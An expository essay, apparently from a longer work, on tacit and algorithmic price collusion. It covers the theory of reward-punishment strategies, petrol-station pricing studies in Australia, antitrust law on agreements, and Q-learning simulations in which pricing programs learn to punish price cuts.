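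Their solution is for a firm that sells more than its quota to compensate those that sell less. A firm that cuts its price can then expect to pay more. The cartel in citric acid, a food additive, made such payments through sales between its members, and hired an international accounting firm to audit members' sales reports. In the cartel for lysine, an animal-feed additive, an executive of Archer Daniels Midland told the others that if his company got its 67,000 tons, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for". Payments like these require an explicit arrangement, so they are of little use to sellers who only watch the market.

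Sharing price information can make secret cuts harder. Harrington describes 18 American makers of corrugated containers who told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted. One defendant in the resulting court case said that prices fell by 40% after some of the firms stopped sharing prices.

### Booms and better forecasts

Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued in 1986 that collusion is hardest to sustain during a boom. A firm that undercuts its rivals at such a time wins unusually many sales, while the punishment comes later, when demand may be back to normal.

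Suppose two shops sell the same book, which costs them $10, to customers who will pay up to $20. Each period is equally likely to be slow, with five customers, or busy, with fifteen. If the shops charge $20 and split the customers equally, each earns $25 in a slow period and $75 in a busy one, an average of $50. A shop that undercuts in a busy period gains about $75 immediately and loses an average of $50 in every later period. The threat of permanent competition deters it only if δ is at least 0.6, whereas 0.5 would be enough if demand were constant.

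Shops with a discount factor of 0.55 could still collude, but only by charging less when they are busy, to make undercutting less tempting. The highest price they could sustain is about $15.24 in busy periods and $20 in slow ones.

The shops can respond to a boom in this way only if they can predict it. If they set prices before they know how many customers will arrive, a shop that undercuts can expect to gain only the average of $50. The critical discount factor falls to 0.5, so shops with a discount factor of 0.55 can charge $20 all the time. In this example, better forecasts make the shops worse off and their customers better off.

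Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019), in *Collusion by Algorithm*, apply this reasoning to pricing software. In their model, better forecasts help colluding firms tailor their prices more closely to demand, but also make each firm more tempted to undercut the others when it predicts high demand. This temptation can be strong enough that better forecasting lowers prices and benefits consumers. In *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2024), they suggest that fears about pricing algorithms may be overblown.

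That conclusion depends partly on whether firms can see each other's prices. A firm that forecasts demand accurately knows how much it should have sold, so it can tell whether low sales came from a rival's secret price cut or from weak demand. Martin and Rasch (2022) find that when secret cuts are possible, colluding firms' profits first fall and then rise as prediction improves. With perfect prediction, the market works as if every price were visible. Forecasting software could therefore weaken or strengthen collusion, depending on how accurate it is.

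### Unequal costs and fast reactions

Economists generally expect collusion to be easier among similar firms, a view that Davies and Olczak (2008) call conventional wisdom in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*. Suppose one of the two bookshops pays $8 per book while the other still pays $10, and ten customers come every period. If collusion failed, the cheaper shop could charge just under $10, take all the customers and earn about $20 per period. A price war would therefore hurt it less than its rival, which would earn nothing. If the shops charge $20 and split the customers equally, the critical discount factor is 0.6 for the cheaper shop and 0.5 for the other. Giving the cheaper shop about 55% of the customers would make the factor about 0.55 for both, but shops that don't talk would have to find this division by themselves.

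How quickly rivals react also matters. If they take a month to notice a price cut, the cut may be well worth making. Software that checks prices constantly could put firms in much the same position as the two petrol stations that can read each other's signs, so automatic monitoring could make collusion easier to sustain even if the software learned nothing.

Faster information doesn't always raise prices, however. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied petrol retailers that had all been receiving fast, detailed data on each other's prices. After an antitrust settlement, one retailer lost access to the data while the others kept it, and price competition weakened. Byrne and colleagues attribute this to commitment: a retailer that cannot see its rivals' prices cannot react to them quickly, so its rivals can count on its price staying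 the same.

### Reaching a high price without talking

The best evidence of how sellers might coordinate without talking comes from petrol stations. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, collected daily prices for petrol stations in Perth, Australia, from 2001 to 2015. Stations had to submit the next day's prices to the state government by 2 pm and could not change them for 24 hours. The government published every price online, so retailers set prices simultaneously and could see all their rivals' past prices, much like firms in the standard theory.

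Petrol prices in Perth moved in cycles, typically jumping by about 11 cents a litre in one day and then falling by a cent or so a day until the next jump. In April 2009, BP, the largest retailer, began raising its prices every Wednesday, and its rivals followed on Thursdays. In August, Caltex switched to Fridays and the other rivals followed. BP kept to Wednesdays for four months, which left its prices 10–15% above its rivals' for two days a week. It then moved to Fridays too, and without a leader the cycle became unstable. Byrne and de Roos call this a price war between BP and Caltex.

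In March 2010, BP skipped its Wednesday increase for one week and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday. A week later, Caltex, Coles and Woolworths all raised prices on Thursday, and some of BP's stations went back to leading on Wednesday. About ten weeks after that, BP skipped Wednesday again. This time Coles and Woolworths did not raise prices on Thursday, so they apparently still needed BP to go first. In later trials they raised prices without BP going first. By August 2012, BP had stopped leading, and all four chains were raising prices on the same day. They had also settled on cutting prices by exactly 2 cents a day between increases.

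The average retail margin in Perth rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins also rose in other Australian cities, but Perth's rose by 1.00 to 3.49 cents more, depending on the data included.

Byrne and de Roos interpret BP's price changes as messages to its rivals, although they cannot rule out phone calls. BP could lead partly because it was the largest retailer, so differences in size may help firms coordinate even if differences in cost make collusion harder to sustain. The evidence that a threat kept margins high is less direct. Estimates from another petrol market suggest a station can increase its sales by about 20% by cutting its price 1%, so undercutting should have been tempting. The retailers' restraint suggests they expected rivals to respond, but the study does not isolate a punishment for undercutting.

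Retailers elsewhere have used price wars more deliberately. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes petrol retailers that used their prices to bargain over how to share profits, trying several kinds of price war over three years before reaching a stable arrangement. UNSW BusinessThink's article on Byrne's Melbourne research, *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, reports that the dominant retailer tolerated some delay by a smaller rival but collapsed the price cycle when the delay grew too long. This looks more like a reward-punishment strategy than anything in the Perth study. The Melbourne retailers did not speak to each other, whereas Australian petrol cartels in the 1990s needed 40 to 45 phone calls to coordinate.

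Cartels that can talk have other ways to deal with cheating. Genesove and Mullin's 2001 study of the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American sugar refiners, found that members cheated but the others retaliated only to a limited extent. Members used their meetings partly to establish whether a suspicious price was cheating. Levenstein and Suslow, who surveyed research on cartels in 2006, concluded that cheating breaks up some of them, but that new competitors and changing market conditions are bigger problems. They also found that price wars often arise from bargaining over the terms of an agreement.

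A price war in the historical record therefore may not have been a punishment for cheating, and sellers may have faced a threat of punishment even where no price war occurred. The Sugar Institute is harder to reconcile with the simplest versions of the theory, because its members cheated and no severe punishment followed.

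## Why do studies of pricing algorithms look for punishment and not just high prices?

Researchers can test how pricing algorithms respond to a price cut by making one trained program cut its price once and recording how both programs then price. This *forced-deviation test*, known in the literature as an impulse response, has become the usual way to decide whether programs that charge high prices are colluding. Anyone who studies an old cartel such as the Sugar Institute has to work from what the firms did, and cannot find out how they would have responded to a price cut that nobody made.

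### A definition based on strategies

Studies look for punishment because it is part of how Harrington defines collusion in his article about the two booksellers. He writes that firms collude when they "use strategies that embody a reward–punishment scheme", which rewards a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punishes it for departing. For Harrington, collusion is the link between a firm's price today and its rivals' prices later, and high prices are only a result of that link.

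By this definition, two firms that use grim trigger are colluding, while two firms that price high whatever happens are not, although their customers pay the same. A firm that uses grim trigger against a rival that always prices low isn't colluding either, because Harrington requires all the firms to use such strategies.

Calvano and colleagues used this definition in their simulations. They wrote that prices above the competitive level are "not, per se, genuine proof of collusion", and that earlier studies had looked at outcomes instead of strategies. Their programs responded to a forced price cut with a temporary price war, and they presented this as the first clear evidence that pricing programs could learn collusive strategies by themselves.

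### High prices by mistake

In a simulation, researchers can easily rule out some innocent causes of high prices. They choose the costs and the demand, so they can calculate the competitive price exactly and know that no price floor or cost increase is responsible. It is harder to rule out that the software has failed to find the most profitable price.

In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) simulated firms that choose how much to produce rather than what price to charge. The less the firms produce, the higher the price. Each firm used *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a table of estimated long-run profit for each choice in each situation and updates the estimate for a choice after trying it. The firms generally produced less than they would under one-period competition, which Waltman and Kaymak called collusion, though they did not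 usually reach the monopoly outcome.

Some of these programs could remember past output and gave weight to future profit, so they could in principle have learned to punish. Others had no memory and counted only the current period's profit, so they could neither respond to a rival's past output nor be deterred by later punishment. Yet, as Calvano and colleagues point out, the programs without memory cut output even more than those with it. If threats of punishment had been keeping output low, the programs that could not make them should have produced more.

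Waltman and Kaymak saw the result as a strength of Q-learning, since few other models of learning could explain collusive behaviour among firms that can neither punish nor talk. Calvano and colleagues suspected that the programs had failed to learn the best strategy. Such programs start by trying options at random and gradually stop experimenting. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) suggests that Waltman and Kaymak's programs stopped experimenting too quickly to learn well. The programs with memory may not have made the same mistake. They might have been punishing each other, but their low output alone could not show it.

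### Would a mistake last?

Calvano and colleagues also separate collusion from mistakes for a practical reason. They expect that programs that grossly fail to optimise "would, in all likelihood, be dismissed quickly", and so would hardly concern a competition authority. Harrington's two-price market shows why an owner might dismiss one program and keep another. Suppose both firms have been charging the high price, the discount factor is 0.9, and firm I's owner is considering new software that always charges the low price.

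| Firm II's rule | Firm I's total discounted profit with the old software | With the new software |
|---|---|---|
| Price high whatever happens | 40 | 60 |
| Grim trigger | 40 | 24 |

If firm II never reacts, the new software raises firm I's profit by half. Firm II's owner has the same incentive to switch, and once both have switched, prices are no longer high and each firm earns a total of 20. If firm II uses grim trigger, the new software cuts firm I's profit by 40%. High prices that depend on punishment can therefore last even when both owners fully understand their choices.

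In practice, owners may not notice a mistake. Harrington's two booksellers, for example, couldn't learn from their accounts that undercutting could have earned more. To find out, an owner would have to try low prices for long enough to see how the rival responds.

The mistake doesn't require unusual software either. According to *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), firms that run separate pricing experiments with textbook methods can often end up with prices that look collusive, across many algorithms and many kinds of market. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that a high price can persist without punishment, and notes that tests for punishment can miss such cases.

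Better software would correct some of these mistakes. Calvano and colleagues' 2023 paper notes that programs are less prone to them if they update their estimates for every price, not just the one they tried. But to calculate what the other prices would have earned, a program needs information about the market that the seller may not have. The argument that mistakes will disappear is therefore strongest for sellers who understand their market well.

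### A model already built for cartels

Economists also had a ready-made theory of punishment, which Harrington regards as the common foundation of all theories of collusion.

Calvano and colleagues used the standard version of the theory, in which firms set prices at the same time in every period and can respond to past prices. In most earlier simulations, two firms took turns setting prices, and each had to keep its price for two periods. Calvano and colleagues object that software can change prices much faster, and that being unable to change a price may make coordination easier.

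The standard model also predicts that collusion will fail when firms are very impatient, because punishment can't deter them. So if programs that give almost no weight to the future still charge the monopoly price, something other than the threat of punishment must explain it.

Economists developed the theory for firms that look ahead and compare an immediate gain with a later loss. This description may not fit a program that looks up numbers in a table. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, follow den Boer and colleagues in avoiding talk of threats, because they hold that nothing tempts or deters an algorithm. They ask instead whether each program's rule is a best response to the other's, which keeps the theory's mathematics without assuming that a program has expectations or intentions.

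### What competition law forbids

Competition law does not use Harrington's definition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and courts have come to treat these as "agreements". Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. The US Supreme Court has described an agreement as a "meeting of minds", and the EU's General Court as a "concurrence of wills".

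Harrington explains that courts also consider how firms reached their understanding, so relying on each other to follow a reward-punishment strategy may not be enough, even though it might seem to meet these descriptions. Courts require evidence that tends to rule out independent action, which in practice nearly always means evidence that the firms communicated. It can be enough for firms to express their intentions less directly than through an explicit offer and acceptance, and to rely on each other to act on them.

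Harrington describes a sequence in which communication leads to collusion and collusion leads to high prices. Only the communication is illegal in the United States. The federal judge Richard Posner wrote that Section 1 "does not require sellers to compete" but only forbids them to agree not to. He also wrote that a firm may lawfully raise its price, expecting its competitors to follow and fearing the consequences if they don't, as long as the firms have not communicated about it. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow found it ironic that the law punishes firms heavily for helping each other collude but allows them to collude if they can do so without help.

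Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, gave a reason for this in *Clamp-All Corp. v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988). He considered such pricing undesirable but thought it "close to impossible" to devise a remedy courts could enforce, because a judge can't sensibly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react. A bookshop deciding whether to charge $12 or $11.99 has to think about what the shop across the road will do, even if they compete fiercely. Such an order could also prevent the bookshop from matching a rival's price cut.

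Harrington adds a problem of evidence. If one firm raises its price and the other follows, the second may have accepted an invitation to collude, or both may be paying more for their supplies. A court can't observe the managers' thinking to find out which. If it tried to infer strategies from prices, firms would have trouble knowing in advance whether their conduct was legal, and the law would deter collusion less well.

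### Can software make an agreement?

Harrington argues that firms whose programs learn to collude do not violate Section 1. He assumes that the programs see only ordinary market data, such as past prices and sales, and send no other messages, so there is no communication to present in court. The firms' conduct also does not meet the definition of an agreement, because each manager installed the software independently and did not foresee that it would lead to collusion.

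A company is responsible for its employees' antitrust violations even if they acted against its instructions, so a court might conceivably treat software the same way. But the company would be liable only if the programs themselves had a meeting of minds. Harrington cites the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person in a closed room answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Searle concluded that following formal rules is not enough for understanding.

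Harrington acknowledges that others reject this argument. But he thinks that even if a program could understand what it was doing, an agreement would also require firm I's program to understand that firm II's was pricing high because it expected firm I's to do the same. He doubts that a court would accept that a program understood this. The US Department of Justice took a similar position in 2017, when it wrote that competitors who independently adopt the same pricing algorithm are unlikely to be liable without concerted action.

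Gosselin and colleagues (2017) disagreed, arguing that a company can't excuse itself by showing that its software learned anticompetitive behaviour without the company's knowledge, since the programmers could have made the software comply with the Sherman Act. Harrington replies that complying with the Act means avoiding the kinds of communication that the law forbids between managers. If managers may lawfully coordinate through their prices alone, a program that does the same also complies.

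The reasons for tolerating tacit collusion between people may not apply to software. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), a short article on competition policy, argues that authorities tolerate tacit collusion because they believe it is rare, hard to detect and hard to remedy. But learning programs may collude more easily than people do, and an authority can obtain a program and test it in a simulated copy of the market. It could also tell a firm to stop using a program that tends to collude, whereas managers who have learned to collude tacitly can't forget how.

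The article has the least support for the first of these claims. It compares pricing to chess and Go, where learning programs far outperform people, but reports no clear evidence yet. The analogy is weak because a chess player wins at the opponent's expense, while colluding firms have to settle on strategies that benefit them both. The claim about detection is stronger. Harrington also argues that a court cannot see a manager's strategy but can in principle examine a program's pricing rule, or test how the program responds to different prices. He bases his proposal to ban certain pricing algorithms on this difference.

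Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that existing antitrust law already covers tacit collusion by algorithms, because the assumptions that justify tolerating tacit collusion by humans don't hold for algorithms. Fisher (2025), writing for the American Antitrust Institute, reports no consensus on the question.

### Early warnings and doubts

The idea that software could help sellers keep prices high is older than the simulations. In 2000, the economist Hal Varian suggested that online sellers might come to match each other's price cuts before any customer could buy at the lower price. Legal scholars took up the subject in the 2010s, and *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) summarises two of the main contributions. Salil Mehra called for guidelines and good practices before problems arose. Ariel Ezrachi and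 Maurice Stucke classified the ways in which algorithms might lead to collusion, and proposed action on market transparency and restrictions on the data that algorithms use.

Ezrachi and Stucke's book *Virtual Competition* (2016) brought the worry to a wider audience. Klein's *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion* (2020) says the book predicted that algorithms might end competition as we know it. Algorithms could make price agreements between firms more effective, and self-learning programs might one day collude without any agreement.

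In March 2017 Margrethe Vestager, the European Commissioner for Competition, warned that "companies can't escape responsibility for collusion by hiding behind a computer program". Two months later Maureen Ohlhausen, the acting chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave a speech titled "Should We Fear the Things That Go Beep in the Night?" The OECD published a paper on algorithms and collusion that year. The Canadian competition authority and its British counterpart, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), followed with papers in 2018. The French and German authorities published a joint report in 2019, and the CMA published another paper on algorithms in 2021.

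These discussions sometimes concerned different things. Network Law Review quotes an OECD definition of algorithmic collusion that covers firms' use of algorithms "as a facilitating factor for collusion", and objects that it includes schemes people have decided on. The two poster sellers who used software to carry out their agreement on Amazon would fit that definition, but their case poses no new legal problem. Vestager's warning fits them better than Harrington's booksellers, who have no collusion of their own to hide.

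Several economists doubted that programs would learn to collude by themselves. Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steven Tadelis argued in 2018 that the main obstacle to collusion is often the difficulty of coordinating different firms in a complicated market, especially if they can't talk. Faster reactions don't remove this obstacle. According to Dorner's *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), Ulrich Schwalbe concluded that collusion between algorithms is far harder to achieve than legal scholars assume.

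Bruno Salcedo argued in 2015 that optimised algorithms would inevitably end up colluding. But in his model each program can periodically read the other's code while that code stays fixed, and Calvano and colleagues consider the practical relevance of his result controversial. According to Brattle's *Pricing Algorithms and Collusion* (2021), an FTC hearing in November 2018, whose panellists included Harrington, Kühn and Stucke, showed that experts disagreed widely. Some people in the wider debate wanted to make all tacit collusion illegal. Harrington wrote that he was "skeptical of anyone who thinks they know" whether programs could learn to collude in an actual market.

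Kühn and Tadelis's doubt is another reason to look at strategies. If programs start with no plan and later respond to price cuts in a way that keeps both prices high, they have overcome the coordination problem. High prices alone don't show this, because two programs can make the same mistake without coordinating.

### Does the mechanism matter?

A customer who pays $15 for a book that would have cost $11 in a competitive market is $4 worse off, whether the shops' pricing programs punish price cuts or have merely failed to learn that a cut would be profitable. A competition authority that looked only for punishment could therefore leave a lot of harm unaddressed.

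The mechanism matters more when the authority chooses a remedy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that an authority can monitor high prices whatever their cause, but can deter a program only if the program has a rule that responds to deterrence. For example, if a regulator in Harrington's two-price market prohibited pricing rules that depend on a rival's past prices, firms could not use grim trigger, and the high price would no longer be an equilibrium. The prohibition would not affect two programs without memory that had both settled on the high price by mistake.

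Some researchers define algorithmic collusion by its outcome instead. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the term for any supracompetitive prices that algorithms set, though it acknowledges that collusion in the narrower sense is only one cause of such prices. It also reports that Abada and colleagues (2024) apply the term to persistent supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed, without requiring punishment. Harrington co-authored the Abada paper, although his own definition is narrower.

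Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, define when an algorithm is plausibly *not* colluding. They want a standard that a firm can meet whatever its rivals' algorithms do, and under their definition a seller that makes the best use of its information is not colluding. This conflicts with Harrington's approach, under which two firms that each keep prices high because the other uses grim trigger would be colluding, even though each is maximising its profit. Hartline and colleagues accept this kind of gap because a regulator can't see into sellers' minds, and they compare their standard to how the law treats human sellers who have made no explicit agreement.

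### Spurious, genuine and authentic collusion

Conjeaud and colleagues count at least three phenomena that researchers call algorithmic collusion. Some programs estimate demand as if they had no competitors, so they set their prices too high. Others have no memory but still settle on high prices together. Programs of the third kind, which has received the most attention, learn to reward and punish.

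In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues introduced the labels *genuine* collusion, for high prices sustained by a reward-punishment strategy, and *spurious* collusion, for high prices that persist only because the programs are missing opportunities to earn more. One way to tell the two apart is to erase the programs' memory or set their discount factor close to zero, which removes something punishment needs. Genuine collusion should then disappear, but spurious collusion may not. Calvano and colleagues classify Waltman and Kaymak's result as spurious and their own 2020 result as genuine.

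A survey by Tang adds the label *authentic*. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this is Tang's name for a definition by den Boer and colleagues. To meet it, collusion between programs must be a cartel risk in practice, so programs might collude genuinely in a simulation and still fall short. In the version of their paper that *Management Science* published in June 2026, den Boer and colleagues argue that Q-learning often falls short. They say it can learn collusive equilibria only over periods too long to matter to the firm. The simulations also commit competitors to the same algorithm, with the same settings and list of possible prices, and start both programs at the same moment. The firms have to keep using this algorithm even though the first alternative pricing rule would earn them more. Den Boer and colleagues suspect that real firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to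 match their software so closely.

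## Do pricing algorithms learn to punish price cuts?

Most of the evidence comes from simulations of Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Waltman and Kaymak used. Real sellers are unlikely to rely on Q-learning alone, but it is simple enough that researchers can see everything a program has learned. In these simulations, pairs of programs usually learn to keep prices high and to answer a price cut with a short price war. Learning this takes them hundreds of thousands of periods.

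### How Q-learning works

In Harrington's two-price market, the table of a Q-learning program that remembers only the last period's prices has four rows, one for each situation, and two columns, one for each price. Each entry, or *Q-value*, estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price now and pricing as well as possible afterwards. After each period, the program revises the entry it has just used:

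new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × highest estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the latest experience. The term in the second pair of brackets is the value estimated from that experience, which is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the situation that followed.

Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and both firms have just priced high. Firm I's program estimates the value of pricing high again at 78 and the value of undercutting at 80, so it undercuts and earns 6. Firm I has now priced low and firm II high, and the program's highest estimate for that situation is 70. Based on this latest result, undercutting is worth 6 + 0.95 × 70 = 72.5, so the program's new estimate for undercutting is 0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 72.5, or about 78.9. That is still slightly above the 78 for pricing high. If the program undercuts again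 after both firms have priced high, with the same result, the estimate falls to about 77.9 and the program switches to the high price.

Nobody has told the program that its rival might retaliate, so retaliation affects the calculation only through the 70, which will be low if the periods after a price cut have usually been unprofitable.

The program sometimes picks a price at random, because it might never discover a better price if it always chose the one with the highest estimate. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the probability of a random choice in period *t* is e^(−β*t*). This probability starts at 1 and falls faster when β is higher.

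A single Q-learning program in an unchanging environment will eventually find the best strategy, under fairly mild conditions. This guarantee no longer holds when two programs learn at once, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. Researchers therefore let the programs play and then check what they have learned.

### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues placed two programs in the logit market described earlier, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Each program could choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It stored both firms' prices from the last period, so it could face 225 situations, and its table had 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95. A session ended once both programs' preferred prices had stayed the same in every situation for 100,000 periods. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of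 α and β and ran 1,000 sessions for each.

They measured the *profit gain*, Δ, which is the firms' profit above the competitive level as a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. It is 0 under competition and 1, or 100%, under monopoly. The average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of α and β. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but seldom as high as the monopoly price.

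The researchers looked more closely at one combination, with α at 0.15 and β at 0.000004. Experimentation fades slowly at this setting, with half of all choices still random after about 173,000 periods and about 2% after a million. The average profit gain was 85%, and the programs settled into several patterns.

| Pattern | Share of sessions | Average profit gain | Both programs play best responses on path |
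|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the same constant price | 28% | 87% | 69% |
| Each charges a different constant price | 37% | 86% | 66% |
| Prices repeat every two periods | 24% | 85% | 29% |
| Prices repeat over a longer cycle | 12% | 79% | 3% |
| All sessions | 100% | 85% | 51% |

For the last column, the researchers held one program's rule fixed, calculated the most profitable response to it and compared this with the other program's behaviour. In about half the sessions, each program was playing a best response to the other at the prices they had settled on. In the rest they came close, and the average loss from falling short of a best response was 0.2% of discounted profit across all sessions. The average profit gain was the same in both groups of sessions, so the high prices did not depend on the programs' mistakes.

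The programs did less well off path, which is unsurprising because they visit many of the 225 possible situations only by chance. They very rarely played best responses in all of them, as subgame perfection requires, although the average loss was still under 2%. Most of the learned threats are therefore not fully credible in the theory's strict sense. That matters less for software than for a manager who can reconsider, because a program follows its rule until new experience changes its estimates.

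### Forcing a price cut

To see what kept prices high, the researchers ran the forced-deviation test on each session once it had settled. The test made a program cut its price for one period, to the price that would earn it the most in that period.

On average, the rival responded by cutting its price too, and the two programs then gradually raised their prices again. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. In that period, the program that had been forced to cut charged only slightly more than its rival. In most sessions, prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods.

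The demand function shows why the cut was unprofitable. At 1.78, each firm earns about 0.323 per potential customer. A firm that makes the most profitable cut, to about 1.60, earns 0.355 for one period. If both firms then charge 1.54, each earns 0.250, so the firm that cut its price loses more than twice what it gained in the first period of the price war alone. Calvano and colleagues found that cuts from 1.78 lowered the deviator's discounted profit by 3–4% over the whole episode. Across all sessions, more than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

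They repeated the test with every other possible price cut, and nearly all were unprofitable too. Punishments were also harsher at settings of α and β where profit gains were higher, with a correlation of 0.76. One would expect this if the threat of punishment sustained the high prices, but a correlation cannot establish that it did.

The programs never learned grim trigger, the strategy that theorists use most. Under grim trigger, the first experimental price cut would have kept both programs at low prices until their experiments happened to bring both back to high prices together. Programs that return to high prices after a price war earn more while both are still experimenting. In 92% of sessions, the programs would have returned to their usual prices from any of the 225 situations, including those in which both had cut prices.

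The programs' behavior is closer to Abreu's stick-and-carrot strategy, a severe price war followed by a return to high prices. But their price wars were milder than they could have been, with prices staying well above the competitive level, and the recovery was gradual.

### Programs that cannot punish

Calvano and colleagues also removed the programs' memory of past prices and lowered their discount factor, the two changes that should make genuine collusion disappear. Programs without memory earned only slightly more than competitive profits. Part of this small gain arises because the list of prices they choose from does not include the exact competitive price. If both programs charged the nearest price above it, the profit gain would already be 12%.

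Making the algorithms less patient had a similar effect. Their profit gain fell from over 80% to 16% as the discount factor fell to 0.35, slightly below the minimum at which grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price.

But when the researchers lowered δ further, the profit gain rose slightly, although punishment should have even less effect on such programs. They suspect this is a side effect of the update formula. The weight of new information relative to the table's existing contents is roughly α(1 − δ). Lowering δ from 0.95 to 0 makes this weight 20 times larger, so each random price the rival sets changes the estimates sharply and the program learns less reliably. Whatever the reason, a small profit gain is weak evidence of collusion, since even programs that give future profits no weight can produce one.

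### Less convenient markets

The average profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. This decline seems slower than among human sellers. Some of it occurred because the programs learned less well, as the table grows from 3,375 entries with two firms to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four. When the researchers gave three programs more time to experiment, the gain rose to nearly 75%. Punishments were generally longer and harsher than with two firms.

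Unequal costs also reduced the profit gain less than economists might expect. When one firm's unit cost was half the other's, the gain was still 76%, and the less efficient firm received a disproportionate share of the extra profit. Random changes in demand lowered the gain to 80% or 70%, depending on their size.

Collusion was weakest when a competitor entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. The profit gain fell below 60%, both programs played best responses on path in fewer than 10% of sessions, and the punishments were often too mild to make a price cut unprofitable. Sellers enter and leave real markets too, so this result seriously limits how far the main finding applies.

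### Taking turns

In the 2020 experiment, the programs updated their prices simultaneously. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, argues that competing programs are unlikely to do this and has them take turns instead. Each price lasts for two periods, and a program responds only to its rival's current price. It can therefore punish a cut without storing any past prices.

In Klein's model, two firms sell an identical product that costs nothing to supply. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, and total demand is 1 minus the price. The firms choose from seven prices between 0 and 1, and the monopoly price is 0.5. The update formula has an extra term because a program earns profit twice from each price, once against the rival's old price and once against the rival's new price.

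After 500,000 periods, both programs were playing best responses and earning more than the competitive benchmark in 667 of 1,000 runs. In 241 of these, they had reached the monopoly price. Klein forced one program to cut its price in those 241 runs, which set off a downward price spiral that cost that program more than it had gained. After a few periods, one of the programs jumped back to the monopoly price. The cut was bound to be unprofitable because Klein had selected runs in which neither program could gain by changing its strategy, but the test still shows what the punishment looked like.

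The result depends heavily on how many prices the programs can choose from. With 25 prices instead of seven, they almost never reached mutual best responses. Prices moved in cycles, falling in small steps and then jumping, like petrol prices in Perth. The same program always raised its price first, and the other profited by undercutting it. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but one program could have earned more with a different strategy, so these high prices do not meet Klein's definition of a collusive equilibrium.

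### When the rival's move is hidden

In both experiments, the programs could see each other's prices. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), by the four economists who ran the 2020 experiment, tests what happens when programs can't see each other's prices. It uses a version of Green and Porter's model, in which firms choose their output and see only the market price, so producing extra output is the equivalent of secretly cutting the price.

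The market price equaled a demand level, either 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus the two firms' total output. On average, each firm would produce 100 under competition and 75 under monopoly. The programs remembered only the last market price, and about a third of the possible prices could have resulted from either extra output or weak demand.

The profit gain was 76%, compared with 80% when demand fluctuated but the programs could see each other's output. After allowing for other differences between the two cases, Calzolari and colleagues estimate that hiding output lowered the gain by about 9 percentage points. The effect roughly doubled when demand fluctuated more.

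Despite their short memories, the programs could fight a price war for several periods and then stop, because the size of the punishment depended on the last price. If they had simply produced more whenever that price was low, the extra output would have kept the price low and the war would never have ended. Instead, they increased output only slightly after a low price, so the price partly recovered. The higher price then led to a milder punishment in the next period.

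For example, suppose demand stays at 300 and each firm normally produces 80, giving a price of 140. Each firm produces an extra 0.45 units for every unit the last price fell below 140. If one firm secretly produces 90, the price falls to 130. It then recovers to 131, 131.9 and so on, making up about half the shortfall after seven periods. The cheating firm gains 500 at once but loses about 760 in later profit, using a discount factor of 0.95 per period.

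The learned strategies followed this pattern on average, although they varied a lot between sessions. The programs also punished low prices by increasing output even when the cause was weak demand rather than a rival's cheating, as Green and Porter's theory requires.

Longer memories did not raise the profit gain. It was about the same when the programs remembered two periods and fell to 65% when they remembered three, probably because the larger table slowed their learning.

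### Can anyone prove it?

A simulation shows what happened in the cases researchers tried. Mathematical proofs are more general, but so far they cover much simpler settings. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* credits Meylahn and den Boer (2022) and Loots and den Boer (2023) with proving that specific algorithms can learn to collude in a pricing game.

In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) study ordinary Q-learning with one period of memory in *self-play*, where both players use the same table. They prove that tit-for-tat is not stable and that only three rules can be: always pricing low, a one-period version of grim trigger, and win-stay-lose-shift, which means pricing high only after the two firms' prices have matched.

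The proof describes how programs that start by always pricing low can end up with win-stay-lose-shift. In the two-price market with a discount factor of 0.9, each firm earns a total of 20 if both price low forever, and the estimate for the low price drifts towards that figure. If the programs began with a higher estimate for the high price, say 25, the high price eventually has the better estimate and both try it. At first they return to the low price straight afterwards, so prices alternate between high and low. The estimate for abandoning the high price then falls towards 29.5, the value of alternating forever. If the starting estimate for staying with the high price was above 29.5 but below 40, the programs eventually stay with it.

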